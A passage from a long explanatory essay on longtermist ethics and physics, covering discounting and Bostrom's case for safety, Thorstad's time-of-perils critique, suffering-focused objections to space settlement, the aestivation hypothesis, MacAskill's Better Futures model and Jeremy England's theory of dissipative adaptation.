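Discounting future welfare weakens the case for putting safety before speed the most. If we count welfare 1 per cent less for each year we wait for it, a year's delay reduces the value of everything that follows by about 1 per cent. For a civilisation already likely to survive, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then justifies only about one year of delay, rather than 10 million. Even at a hundredth of that discount rate, it justifies only about a century. Bostrom was right that the waste remains enormous under a modest discount, given numbers like 10³⁸, but safety matters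 overwhelmingly more than speed only if the rate is tiny. Most utilitarians refuse to discount welfare by date, though Bostrom suspected that they might have to compromise if our actions could affect infinitely many people.

The comparison between safety and speed depends less on aggregation, the assumption that one person's welfare counts for no less because many others are also happy. Suppose the value of a population stopped rising once it reached a trillion people. On the biological estimate, a hundred stars could support them, so leaving the other stars empty would waste nothing. Safety would still outweigh speed by the same margin, provided that each further century of such a population was worth as much as the one before. The argument therefore requires value to keep adding up over time, but not necessarily over space.

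The argument depends on the assumptions that the future lives would be good, that it matters whether they are lived, and that a very long future is achievable.

### The exception for people already alive

Someone with a person-affecting view denies that it matters whether those lives happen. Bostrom explained why this view leaves distant generations out of the calculation. Almost anything we do that changes the far future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so different people will be born, and we will not have made any particular future person better or worse off.

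If nobody alive in 2003 could live to see the stars settled, extinction would deprive each of those six billion people of about 40 years of life on average. Bostrom considered that a terrible loss, but comparable to the losses from poverty, hunger and disease, so a person-affecting utilitarian might reasonably work on preventing extinction or on any of these other problems.

Bostrom then pointed out that some living people might survive long enough to benefit if medical advances halted ageing. Because people forecast technology so badly, he thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1 per cent. The survivors might enjoy billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds, and a 1 per cent chance of one billion years gives an expected 10 million years. This assumes that extra years and abilities do not soon lose their value, as extra money seems to. Bill Gates, Bostrom noted, does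 not appear dramatically better off than many people with far less money, but he saw no reason to expect the same of longer life and greater mental powers.

On these assumptions, a person-affecting utilitarian has a strong reason to want fast progress, since people who die before the benefits arrive get nothing. A little under 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If everyone alive when the benefits arrived could enjoy them, and they were likely to arrive, a gain of one percentage point in safety would justify little more than a year of delay. The right balance between speed and safety then depends on details, which Bostrom (2026) has since worked through for AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

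### How long a future can we expect?

The most serious published objection accepts Bostrom's ethics and attacks his billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad made it in *High risk, low reward* (2023), using a model that he credits to Ord. Suppose that each century of human existence has value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r.

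If r is 20 per cent, close to what many longtermists believe about the present century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. Reducing this century's risk by f, while leaving later risks as they are, adds fv/r. A reduction of one percentage point therefore adds 0.01 ÷ 0.2, or a twentieth of a century. That is five years, compared with Bostrom's 10 million, because people who escape one catastrophe will probably fall victim to another soon afterwards.

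The model also implies that the more dangerous we think the world is, the less we gain by making one century safer. At a risk of 2 per cent per century, cutting one century's risk by one percentage point would be worth half a century. Thorstad tried several changes to the model that might make reducing risk more valuable. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, cutting it by a tenth in every century adds only five-ninths of a century. If the value of each century grows as the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent is worth about four and a half present centuries.

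Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, made a related complaint about a later estimate of Bostrom's. Even a small rise in humanity's chance of lasting a billion years would be hard to achieve. A billion years is ten million centuries, so to have even a 1 per cent chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep existential risk to about one in two million per century on average, which nobody can arrange by acting in this century alone.

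Longtermists usually reply that the risk will not stay constant. They think we are living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which we can destroy ourselves but have not yet learned to control that power. If the risk is 20 per cent for three centuries and then drops to one in ten million, reducing it by one percentage point now would be worth about 6.4 million years, which is again close to Bostrom's figure.

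Thorstad agrees that this would save the argument, but finds little support for such a drop. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in *Duration of the time of perils*, listed several reasons to expect one, including cheap detection of new diseases and local production that could recover quickly from disruption. The discussion of Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) adds space settlements and stable institutions that could enforce weapons bans for billions of years.

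Another commenter there argued that a constant risk is implausible for statistical reasons. If we think the risk is equally likely to be 20 per cent a century or almost nothing, then surviving ten centuries should make us about 90 per cent confident that it is almost nothing. Our estimate of the risk should therefore fall the longer we survive. This helps Bostrom less than it seems to, for a reason given in a further comment. Reducing the risk once achieves little in a world that was always safe or in one that stays dangerous. The gains are large only in worlds that are dangerous now and safe later.

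The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replied that we need not think such a world likely. At a credence of 1 per cent, the 6.4 million years become 64,000, which is still far longer than any delay we could cause. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answered that even a 1 per cent credence needs an argument. For the "time of perils" view to hold, risk must be very high now, fall within a few centuries by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. He wrote that most detailed stories about the far future, such as one in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, deserve a tiny probability. Yetter-Chappell objected that the carols are far less credible than the time of perils, and that Thorstad's published paper had called the case for it inconclusive, not negligible.

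Yetter-Chappell has the stronger argument about the carols, because nobody has suggested what would bring them about, whereas Shulman did suggest what would make the world safer. The credence would have to be as low as about one in a million for the long future to add only six years to the value of a percentage point. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely.

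But the length of the safe period matters as much as its probability, and Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to meet for the length. Shulman's reasons mostly concern why risk might fall, not what would keep it low for a billion years. Even if the safe period were certain to come, reducing today's risk by one percentage point would be worth only about 65 years if we expected the period to last 10,000 years.

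## When longtermists think expansion would be good, 2004–2025

Thorstad and his critics argued about how long the future might last. A total utilitarian also needs to know how many people will be alive and how well their lives will go. If none of these quantities changes over time, the value of a future is

V = N × w × T,

where N is the number of people alive at any moment, w is their average welfare per year and T is the number of years. If N and w vary, we add up the products year by year. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, describes the value of the future in the same way, as the area under a curve that traces humanity's value over time. The sum resembles Ćirković's total of observer-moments, except that a miserable moment now lowers it.

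The formula does not include energy. Suppose three civilisations each use the whole output of a star like the Sun for a billion years, and each has ten billion inhabitants, the number Bostrom allowed per star. A good year of life counts as +1 and an equally bad one as −1.

| Inhabitants | Average welfare per year | Value of one star | Value of two stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with good lives | +1 | 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
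| Machines that feel nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People with miserable lives | −1 | −10¹⁹ | −2 × 10¹⁹ |

All three are Type II civilisations on the Kardashev scale. Settling a second star doubles whatever welfare the first one contained, so it is good in one case, pointless in another and terrible in the third. Expansion might also help indirectly, by making a civilisation safer (which raises T) or richer (which may raise w), but a welfarist sees no value in expansion beyond these effects.

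In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argued that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. They first assumed that value equals total welfare, but thought their conclusion would hold under several other assumptions. They cited estimates ranging from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way for ten trillion years. Even a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans settle the galaxy adds 10³² lives to the expected total. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Paper summary*, they concluded that any reasonable estimate of this total is at least 10²⁴.

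For comparison, they estimated that $100 spent on bed nets against malaria saves 0.025 lives. If there are 10²⁴ lives to come, $100 spent on preventing extinction would have to lower the risk by about 2.5 parts in 10²⁶ to do as much good. This assumes that a future life will be roughly as valuable as one saved today.

### A rich civilisation with nobody in it

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) described how average welfare could fall to zero while the economy kept growing. He was arguing against the belief that evolution will keep producing things we value, as it produced minds, language and reason.

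In Bostrom's main scenario, people learn to copy human minds onto computers, and some of these "uploads" make many copies of themselves. Engineers then separate out individual abilities, such as arithmetic or language, and sell them as modules. An upload that hires the best module for each task outcompetes one that does the work itself. Eventually uploads hire modules even to make their decisions, and there may then be no complete human-like minds left, only modules trading with one another. We don't normally think that a corporation has feelings beyond those of its staff, and Bostrom saw no reason to be confident that a network of modules would have any. Such a society could be richer and cleverer than ours, but "there would be nobody there to benefit from it". He returned to this scenario in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

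In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but have time only for drudgery. Bostrom argued that modern comfort depends on the accident that people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Uploads could double their numbers in days. If those most eager to copy themselves came to dominate, the population would outgrow the economy and incomes would fall to subsistence.

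People and animals spend a great deal of effort on things with no obvious use, including birdsong, jokes and parties. Biologists explain some of this as a way of advertising qualities that are hard to fake. Bostrom doubted that play and consciousness would survive as such advertisements, since uploads have no need to court a mate and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly.

Conscious beings can lose this competition without dying out. Suppose they and the unconscious modules start with equal wealth, and theirs grows by 2 per cent a year while the modules' grows by 3 per cent. After a thousand years, the conscious group is about 400 million times richer than it was, but has only about 1/17,000 of the modules' wealth. That might not matter in an endless universe, but if the number of stars is limited, the modules would take nearly all of them. Bostrom counted this lost opportunity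 as a disaster even if the conscious group lived on in comfort.

He thought that if competition led to this, only a "singleton", a single authority with no rivals, could prevent it. A singleton could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds like ours, whereas a country that did so alone would fall behind its neighbours. Like Huxley, he denied that the fittest are necessarily the best, since a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals.

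Bostrom said we have no strong reason to think competition will or won't lead to this, and that the answer depends on whether consciousness is an extra that uses many resources or a necessary part of intelligence. The founders of e/acc expect unconscious intelligence to be outcompeted. Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay he revised until 2019, also thinks it moderately likely that intelligent civilisations are conscious, since consciousness seems useful for planning and for modelling oneself. He adds that he may lack the imagination to see how else intelligence could work. Even if he is right about whole minds, Bostrom's modules don't need to be whole minds. An arithmetic module, for example, doesn't need to model customers, though the firm that sells its arithmetic might.

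### Could expansion multiply suffering?

Tomasik gives priority to reducing suffering, so he worries about the prospect of a conscious universe. Settlers might make other planets habitable and stock them with wild animals, most of which would die painfully soon after birth. Scientists with a star's worth of computing power might simulate evolution repeatedly, and military planners might simulate battles in enough detail for the simulated soldiers to feel them. The software that runs a civilisation might contain learning algorithms that resemble the pain systems in our brains, and its owners could have strong commercial reasons not to ask whether it suffers.

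A compassionate civilisation might also relieve suffering on the planets it reached. Tomasik expects the suffering caused by greater energy use to outweigh this benefit. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's light, and Greaves and MacAskill note that the solar system offers over two billion times as much sunlight as we have access to now. If a civilisation used all of it, and each joule caused only a billionth as much suffering as it does on Earth, there would still be about twice as much suffering as today.

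He puts the probability that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent. This figure leaves happiness out altogether. A total utilitarian could put it at 99 per cent and still favour expansion, as long as happiness grew by more. The two sides disagree partly about how to weigh one against the other, which we can write as

w = h − k × s,

where h is average happiness, s is average suffering and k is the extra weight that suffering deserves. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates that k is between about 4 and 10 once we allow for uncertainty about ethics. With k at 4, a future is worth having if suffering makes up less than a fifth of all the happiness and suffering in it. With k at 10, the limit is one part in eleven.

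MacAskill thinks most futures will pass such a test. He expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. In his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argued that people often produce good things because they are good but seldom produce bad things because they are bad. That is true, but people can cause suffering without aiming to, as they do when they farm chickens. In one of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that animal farming may cause enough suffering to outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare. The simulations and algorithms that worry Tomasik would also cause suffering as a by-product of something useful.

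Émile Torres has added war to the list of dangers. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, grants that strategists should consider "s-risks", risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, but rejects Torres's "Hobbesian" picture of conflict in space. It warns that taking such arguments too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing there. This would be a loss only if the settlers would flourish, which the two sides dispute.

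A more concrete argument for colonising space is that somebody worse might do it if we don't. Tomasik supposes that aliens would cause one unit of suffering by colonising our region, and that humans who kept their present values would cause half a unit. If there is a 50 per cent chance that those values stop guiding colonisation, and the result is then as bad as with the aliens, human colonisation causes 0.75 units on average. It would therefore reduce suffering only if the chance of aliens arriving in our absence was above 75 per cent. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident, although he admits that other plausible numbers would reverse the result.

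Still, he doesn't want to stop anyone from going. He expects whoever develops the technology to end up with most of the power and to want to use it. He therefore thinks people who care most about suffering would do better to offer to accept expansion if the enthusiasts promise safeguards, such as not spreading wild animals. If both sides kept to this bargain, they would work on raising average welfare, whatever they thought about the balance.

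### How much welfare a joule can buy

In a 2012 blog post, "Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?", Carl Shulman asked how much of each a future engineer could produce. He called hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible "hedonium" and hardware designed for pain "dolorium". He used H for the units of pleasure hedonium produces per joule and D for the units of pain dolorium produces per joule, and wrote that "by symmetry, my default expectation would be that H=D". The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) sets out this argument in a critical reply.

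If a civilisation spends E joules, with a fraction p going to hedonium and q to dolorium, their combined value is

V = E × (pH − k × qD).

If H equals D and k is 1, whether the total is positive or negative depends only on whether hedonium or dolorium gets more energy. If a civilisation gave 5 per cent of its energy to hedonium and 1 per cent to dolorium, the total would be well above zero, but it would be negative if k were 10.

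Ordinary experience suggests that pain is stronger than pleasure. In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Tomasik observes that most of us would not accept minutes of torture in exchange for as many minutes of any joy we have known. Shulman's evolutionary explanation is that an animal can lose its whole chance of having offspring in a minute, but no single meal or mating can gain it as much, so natural selection favored making injury feel worse than success feels good. An engineer designing a mind from scratch would not have to reproduce this imbalance.

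Knutsson objects that nobody has defined the units. He compares the question to asking whether a joule can produce more fear or more pride, which we couldn't answer without knowing how much pride equals a given amount of fear. One proposal is to count the smallest differences a person can notice, but a machine built to pass through as many of these as possible might not seem to us to suffer very badly. He adds that dolorium might be easier to build even if H equaled D. Magnus Vinding separately suggests, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, that if pleasure consists in satisfying needs, no experience can be better than complete contentment, and the best possible experience may be much less intense than the worst.

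Shulman's equality is therefore a guess about quantities that may not exist. Knutsson's objection also applies to the welfarist formula, since calculating w requires subtracting suffering from happiness. We may not need to calculate w in clear cases, because a world of torture is worse than an empty one whatever the units are. But for a civilisation with a good deal of both happiness and suffering, we can't apply the formula until we decide how much happiness offsets a given amount of suffering.

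### Saving energy for a colder universe

If welfare comes from computing, a civilisation might get more welfare from each joule by waiting. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that advanced aliens may already be doing this, which would explain why we don't see them. They called the strategy aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. Ćirković had estimated in 2002 how many lives are lost with each century of delay, but the 2017 paper gave a reason to wait billions of years.

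The argument starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which Ćirković had used in his earlier estimate. The limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the waste heat. In principle a computer can do most of its work reversibly, without erasing any bits, but it will make occasional errors, and correcting them requires erasure. The coldest place to put the heat will eventually be the background radiation, which is cooling as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years the radiation will reach a final temperature roughly 10³⁰ times lower than today's.

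Suppose a civilisation converts all the ordinary matter of a supercluster into energy, about 1.8 × 10⁶² joules on the paper's figures.

| Time of use | Temperature | Minimum cost per bit | Bits erased in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.73 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J | 7 × 10⁸⁴ |
| In 270 billion years | 10⁻⁸ K | 10⁻³¹ J | 2 × 10⁹³ |
| In 1.4 trillion years | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ J | 7 × 10¹¹⁴ |

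At the final temperature, the mass of the Earth would power more computing than the whole observable universe could today. But a machine that cold would need 100 quadrillion years to get rid of the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues thought 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, because below it errors come mainly from quantum effects and further cooling does little to prevent them. Waiting until the universe cools to that temperature still multiplies the total amount of computing by nearly 300 million.

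Only a very patient civilisation would find this attractive. A 300-million-fold gain after 270 billion years is worth waiting for only if the discount rate is below about seven billionths of one per cent a year. The same limit applies to any constant yearly risk of losing the store. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that a mature civilisation would have minimised such risks, and Thorstad questions the same assumption in Bostrom's case for safety.

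Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in the physics. Landauer's limit sets a price in energy only if the computer has to push its entropy into the background radiation. It could push it into something else. Take two objects at different temperatures and run an engine on the heat that flows between them. The engine can drive the erasing machine, which moves entropy out of the computer's memory and into the colder object, until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase on the way is

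(S_max − S) / (k ln 2),

where S is the present entropy of the two objects and S_max the most they could have with the same energy. The difference is their negentropy, so one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error. The hot tea and the cool kitchen from the start of this story have 26 joules per kelvin of it, enough to erase about 2.7 × 10²⁴ bits. The temperature of the sky makes no difference.

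They concluded that waiting would benefit a civilisation only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every difference in temperature and composition within it. The present universe is far from that state. Their calculation also gives a civilisation another reason to expand, because even cold, inert matter would be useful for isolating parts of the background radiation and exploiting the differences between them.

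After this rebuttal, a welfarist has no reason to postpone good lives until the universe is colder. But each bit of negentropy can be used only once, so there is still a reason to keep it from running down before it benefits anyone. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light over its lifetime, so a civilisation able to convert the rest into energy would lose little by letting it shine. It could lose far more to the expansion of the universe, which will isolate clusters of galaxies from one another within roughly 100 billion years. The expansion is therefore a reason to gather matter early, though not to use it quickly.

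Such a civilisation could rank very low on the Kardashev scale. The version that runs at 10⁻⁸ kelvin would have the resources of a whole supercluster but use only about 10¹⁰ watts, as much as a large power station and roughly a thousandth of what humanity uses now. A total utilitarian wouldn't mind, because they care about how much welfare those resources eventually support, however long that takes.

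### Big if good enough

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill made settling space conditional on quality. If civilisation is going to be good enough, he argued, we should hope that it will also be big. *Better Futures* asks how good it is likely to be. Its central model, which MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, set out in more detail, is

expected value = S × F,

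where S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century and F is how good the future will be if we do, as a fraction of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve.

In MacAskill's illustration, which he says is close to his own view, the chance of survival (S) is 80 per cent, and the future if we survive (F) is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best feasible future. Eliminating the risk would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of two points. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good. Raising F to 100 per cent, with the risk unchanged, would bring the expected value to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times the gain from eliminating the risk. If S were 99 per cent and F 1 per cent, that ratio would be 9,801.

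These ratios depend on F being low, but many people would say that a free, peaceful and prosperous world would be close to the best possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe such a world, with a hundred billion very happy people, no war and hardly any suffering. A total utilitarian would still consider its value a tiny fraction of what is possible, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach and even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

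Size alone wouldn't make a future good either. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a very low score on one would make the total low. If there are five independent factors and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average score is 0.5 but the expected product is only about 0.03. People could also be wrong about whether welfare consists only of bliss or includes knowledge and friendship too, and might, for example, fill the galaxies with blissful machines that had neither knowledge nor friends.

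They could even get the sign wrong. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its lifetime welfare exceeds some threshold c, so the value of a population is

number of lives × (average lifetime welfare − c).

If someone ran a digital mind for one happy hour and then deleted it, its life would add to the total under ordinary utilitarianism. Under critical-level utilitarianism, a life adds to the total only if its welfare exceeds a threshold, c. If the mind's hour of happiness came to less than c, it would lower the total, and a galaxy full of such minds would be worse than an empty one.

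MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the low estimate of F has an uncomfortable consequence. They count a future as 10 per cent as good as the best if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. If their happy world of a hundred billion people scores below 10 per cent, that gamble is better than getting the happy world for certain, though they add that it might still be wrong to take the gamble. Many readers will conclude instead that value does not keep rising in proportion to size. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most theories which put a ceiling on value are demanding in some other way. For example, if the ceiling applies separately to good and bad things, devoting one part in 10²² of the universe's resources to bad ends could be enough to spoil the future. But they admit that a few theories avoid this problem,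 and anyone who holds one of those has much less to gain from raising F and correspondingly more to gain from survival.

MacAskill considers tractability the strongest argument against his position. A problem can be 36 times bigger than another and still deserve less effort if nobody knows how to make progress on it. We know more about preventing pandemics than about making a distant civilisation wise. He therefore claims only that improving the future is about as important as making sure there is one.

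He thinks space settlement is one of the areas where work might bring results soon. He and Moorhouse expect the first waves of settlers to capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, because a settled solar system may be easy to defend. If those who claim resources fastest can keep them, most of the universe could go to whoever was most eager to take it, regardless of what they planned to do with it.

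## What Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation says, 2013–2021

The welfarist case for settling other stars uses physics only to estimate how many lives those stars could support. E/acc depends on physics more heavily, and its founders base their claim about self-organising matter partly on Jeremy England's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 2010s. His hypothesis of dissipative adaptation holds that driven matter can drift toward arrangements with a history of absorbing and dissipating work. Matter is driven when something outside keeps doing work on it, as a parent does when pushing a swing. England did not propose that matter always dissipates as much as it can. He started from an exact result about why processes seldom run backward.

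### Why processes seldom run backward

The laws of motion allow any collision between molecules to happen in reverse, yet cold tea never reheats itself with warmth from the kitchen. In 1999 the chemist Gavin Crooks put a number on this asymmetry. Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, compared the probability that a system follows a particular path with the probability that it retraces that path exactly. In the notation England uses,

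P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(ΔQ / kT).

P(forward) is the probability that a system at the start of the path follows it to the end. P(reverse) is the probability that a system at the end, with every velocity reversed, goes back the same way. If an outside force varies during the first trip, it has to vary in the opposite order during the second. ΔQ is the heat that the system releases on the way forward into its surroundings, which must be large enough to stay at a constant temperature T. Physicists call such surroundings a heat bath. The constant k is Boltzmann's, and kT, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules in the kitchen, is roughly the energy a molecule picks up from random jostling. (Crooks counted heat flowing into the system as positive, so his version has a minus sign.)

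Suppose a molecule changes shape and releases 10 kT of heat. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, the change is 22,000 times more likely than its exact reverse. If the molecule releases no heat, the two are equally likely, and each extra 2.3 kT multiplies this ratio by ten. When someone stirs cold tea and a thousandth of a joule turns into heat, the ratio has about 10¹⁷ digits, so nobody will ever see the reverse, in which that heat turns back into motion and pushes the spoon.

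In very small systems, total entropy sometimes falls. Crooks considered a gas in a cylinder whose piston moves in and out regularly. Over a whole number of cycles, the total entropy usually rises but occasionally falls, and a rise of 3k is exp(3), or about 20, times as common as a fall of 3k. Crooks assumed that the particles move randomly and that their next move depends only on their present state, but he put no limit on how hard the piston could push. Most earlier results held only near equilibrium, the state a system reaches when nothing drives it.

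His relation compares the likelihood of a path only with that of its reverse. A change of shape that releases 10 kT could still be much rarer than a different change that releases 1 kT, if the first has to cross a high energy barrier. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that in England's theory, a path that absorbs work is likelier than its reverse, but not necessarily likelier than other paths from the same starting point.

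### How much heat must a bacterium release?

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied this reasoning to things that copy themselves. Imagine a flask of warm broth containing one *E. coli* bacterium. Twenty minutes later it will probably contain two. Physics also allows the flask to go from two bacteria back to one, with the other turning into food again, though the probability is absurdly small. By averaging over all the microscopic paths from one bacterium to two, England obtained

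⟨ΔQ⟩ / kT + ΔS ≥ ln(1 / P_back).

Here ⟨ΔQ⟩ is the average heat released, ΔS is the change in entropy inside the flask, in units of k, and P_back is the probability of returning to one bacterium in the same length of time. The left side is the total entropy produced. The second law requires only that this total be at least zero. England's formula is stricter because its lower bound rises as P_back falls.

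In a 2012 draft of the paper, England worked out the numbers for *E. coli*, which contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold its proteins together. When the bacterium divides, it releases about 220 kT of heat per bond, or 1.5 billionths of a joule in total. To estimate P_back, England argued that for a bacterium to turn back into food, at least all those bonds must break, and one bond lasts about 600 years in water. The surviving bacterium would still be growing, and halting it would be even harder than destroying it. He therefore assumed that it divides slightly early and that one of its daughters also falls apart, so he counted the bonds twice. After allowing up to 10 kT per bond for the order that a new bacterium creates, he concluded that *E. coli* releases less than three times the minimum heat.

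The draft's formula makes the return too unlikely because it divides each bond's chance of breaking by the number of bonds in the cell. Without that division, the minimum is 2 × ln(600 years / 20 minutes) + 10, about 43 kT per bond, and *E. coli* releases about five times as much. This is still remarkably close for an organism that has to cope with many environments besides warm broth.

The bound is a minimum, so a bacterium that wastes heat satisfies it easily but gains nothing by doing so. Dividing in 10 minutes instead of 20 would raise the minimum by only 1.4 kT per bond, or about 3 per cent. Making a copy that lasts longer also raises the minimum, because the copy is harder to undo.

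England used this last point to compare two molecules that might have carried the first genes. Researchers had built an RNA molecule that doubles its numbers in an hour by joining two pieces, and RNA lasts about four years before water breaks it. England calculated that the reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and it actually releases about 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, so the same reaction would release too little energy to copy DNA at that speed. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* presented this as support for the older hypothesis that RNA came first.

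For a simple replicator, one that multiplies at a rate g and decays at a rate δ, the bound becomes

ΔQ / kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g / δ).

It seems to follow that a replicator that releases more heat could grow faster, though the formula doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), the mathematical physicist David Ruelle rederived England's underlying relation using deterministic mechanics instead of random motion, and judged that it rested on "serious physical ideas".

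In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024), Artemy Kolchinsky accepted the underlying relation but found a mistake in how people had applied it to growth and decay. A replicator makes a copy when one individual becomes two, so the exact reverse is for two individuals to meet and become one. That happens at a rate roughly proportional to the square of their number, whereas ordinary decay needs only one individual and so is not the reverse of replication. Kolchinsky showed that a replicator that could both grow and turn back into its ingredients in the way the formula assumes would violate the laws of thermodynamics.

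This objection applies most strongly to the RNA comparison. Water breaks the molecule by a different reaction from the one that joined its pieces, so we can't use DNA's durability in water to work out how much heat its copying must release. The general bound for the flask still holds, because P_back includes every possible way of returning to the starting state.

### When is more dissipation likelier?

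England next asked whether we can use thermodynamics to predict which of several possible states a driven system is most likely to end up in. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2016) begins with a case in which the state that involves more dissipation is more likely.

They imagined a particle in the middle of three wells in a row, with a barrier 10 kT high on either side. Without a drive, the particle is equally likely to hop left or right. Then an outside force rapidly raises and lowers the left well and the left barrier together, by up to 5 kT each way. The particle usually hops left when that barrier is low, and at the lowest point it is exp(5), or about 150, times as likely to go left as right. Averaged over a whole cycle, the ratio is about 27. Because the left well is also low then, the particle drops into it and releases 5 kT of heat. The force then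 lifts the well again, doing work on the particle, but the barrier back to the middle always stays 10 kT above the well.

The intuition behind dissipative adaptation is that a system can use energy from a drive to cross barriers it would rarely cross by random jostling alone. Once the system has lost that energy as heat, it can't use it to cross back. Changes that dissipate a lot of energy therefore tend to last and accumulate.

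The authors had chosen the drive so that the particle would find it equally hard to return from either side. They warned that the idea that driven systems go wherever they dissipate more is "too simple to be true in general", and derived a relation that holds much more widely. For two possible outcomes, A and B, that a system might reach from the same start, it is

ln[P(A) / P(B)] = −Δ ln⟨p / p_eq⟩ + ln[R(A) / R(B)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ,

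where Δ means the value for A minus the value for B.

The first term measures how far the system is from thermal equilibrium within each outcome. Here p is the probability of each microscopic arrangement when the system arrives at an outcome, and p_eq is the probability that arrangement would have if the system had reached equilibrium without leaving that outcome. Other things being equal, the outcome farther from equilibrium is less likely.

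R is the probability that the system retraces a typical path back to its start in the same length of time. The paper restricts R to paths that people would normally observe. An outcome is likelier when it is easier to leave, because a low barrier makes travel easier in both directions. R therefore partly measures how accessible the outcome is. For a seed growing into a plant, R is the chance that the plant shrinks back into a seed by reversing the steps of its growth.

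Ψ is the average work dissipated along the way, divided by kT. The dissipated work is the work done by the drive minus whatever the system has stored as free energy. Only this term corresponds to the popular version of the theory.

Φ is a penalty for unreliable dissipation. It is zero if every journey dissipates the same amount, and it grows as the amounts spread out. If the amounts follow a bell curve, as assumed in the following example, Φ is half their variance, with the amounts measured in units of kT.

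| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Effect on ln[P(A) / P(B)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling towards equilibrium | same | same | 0 |
| Ease of retracing the path (R) | same | same | 0 |
| Average dissipation (Ψ) | 20 | 15 | +5 |
| Standard deviation of dissipation | 4 | 1 | counted in Φ |
| Penalty for unreliability (Φ) | 8 | 0.5 | −7.5 |
| Total | | | −2.5 |

A dissipates a third more than B on average, but B is about 12 times as likely (exp(2.5)). If the path to A were also 100 times easier to retrace, the second term would add 4.6 and A would be about eight times as likely as B. Greater dissipation therefore implies greater likelihood only when the other three terms are equal or cancel.

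Even steady dissipation need not make an outcome more likely. In a system that has settled into a steady state, Ψ and Φ are exactly equal, however much heat it gives off. A motor that turns forever at the same speed dissipates energy without reaching a new state, and under the equation this dissipation does not raise the outcome's probability.

The equation also requires a heat bath at constant temperature, weakly connected to the system, and an outside force that acts on the system but not on the bath and whose pattern looks the same forward and backward in time. The system must evolve for a finite time, but long enough that the details of its starting arrangement no longer affect where it ends up. Anyone who applies the theory to markets or planets has to identify the outside force and the bath and show that these conditions roughly hold.

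### From an equation to a hypothesis

Perunov and his co-authors acknowledged that the equation predicts little by itself. It summarises what follows from conservation of energy and the reversibility of the laws of motion. To use it, we need to know R, and they wrote that anyone who knew the probability of every return journey "may as well run a fully detailed microscopic simulation". Among outcomes with the same R and the same degree of settling, the more likely ones must have a higher Ψ − Φ, but only because the equation relates the quantities that way.

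Their second example has the same limitation. In it, two types of replicator start with one individual each and almost never die, but one type grows twice as fast. If the slower type grows at a rate of 1 per unit of time, after 10 units we expect about 22,000 of the slow type and 485 million of the fast. Among outcomes that are about equally hard to reverse, the ones dominated by the fast type have produced the most entropy and are the most likely. The authors admitted that nobody needs thermodynamics to see which type will win, but they hoped the same description would be useful where the winner is less obvious.

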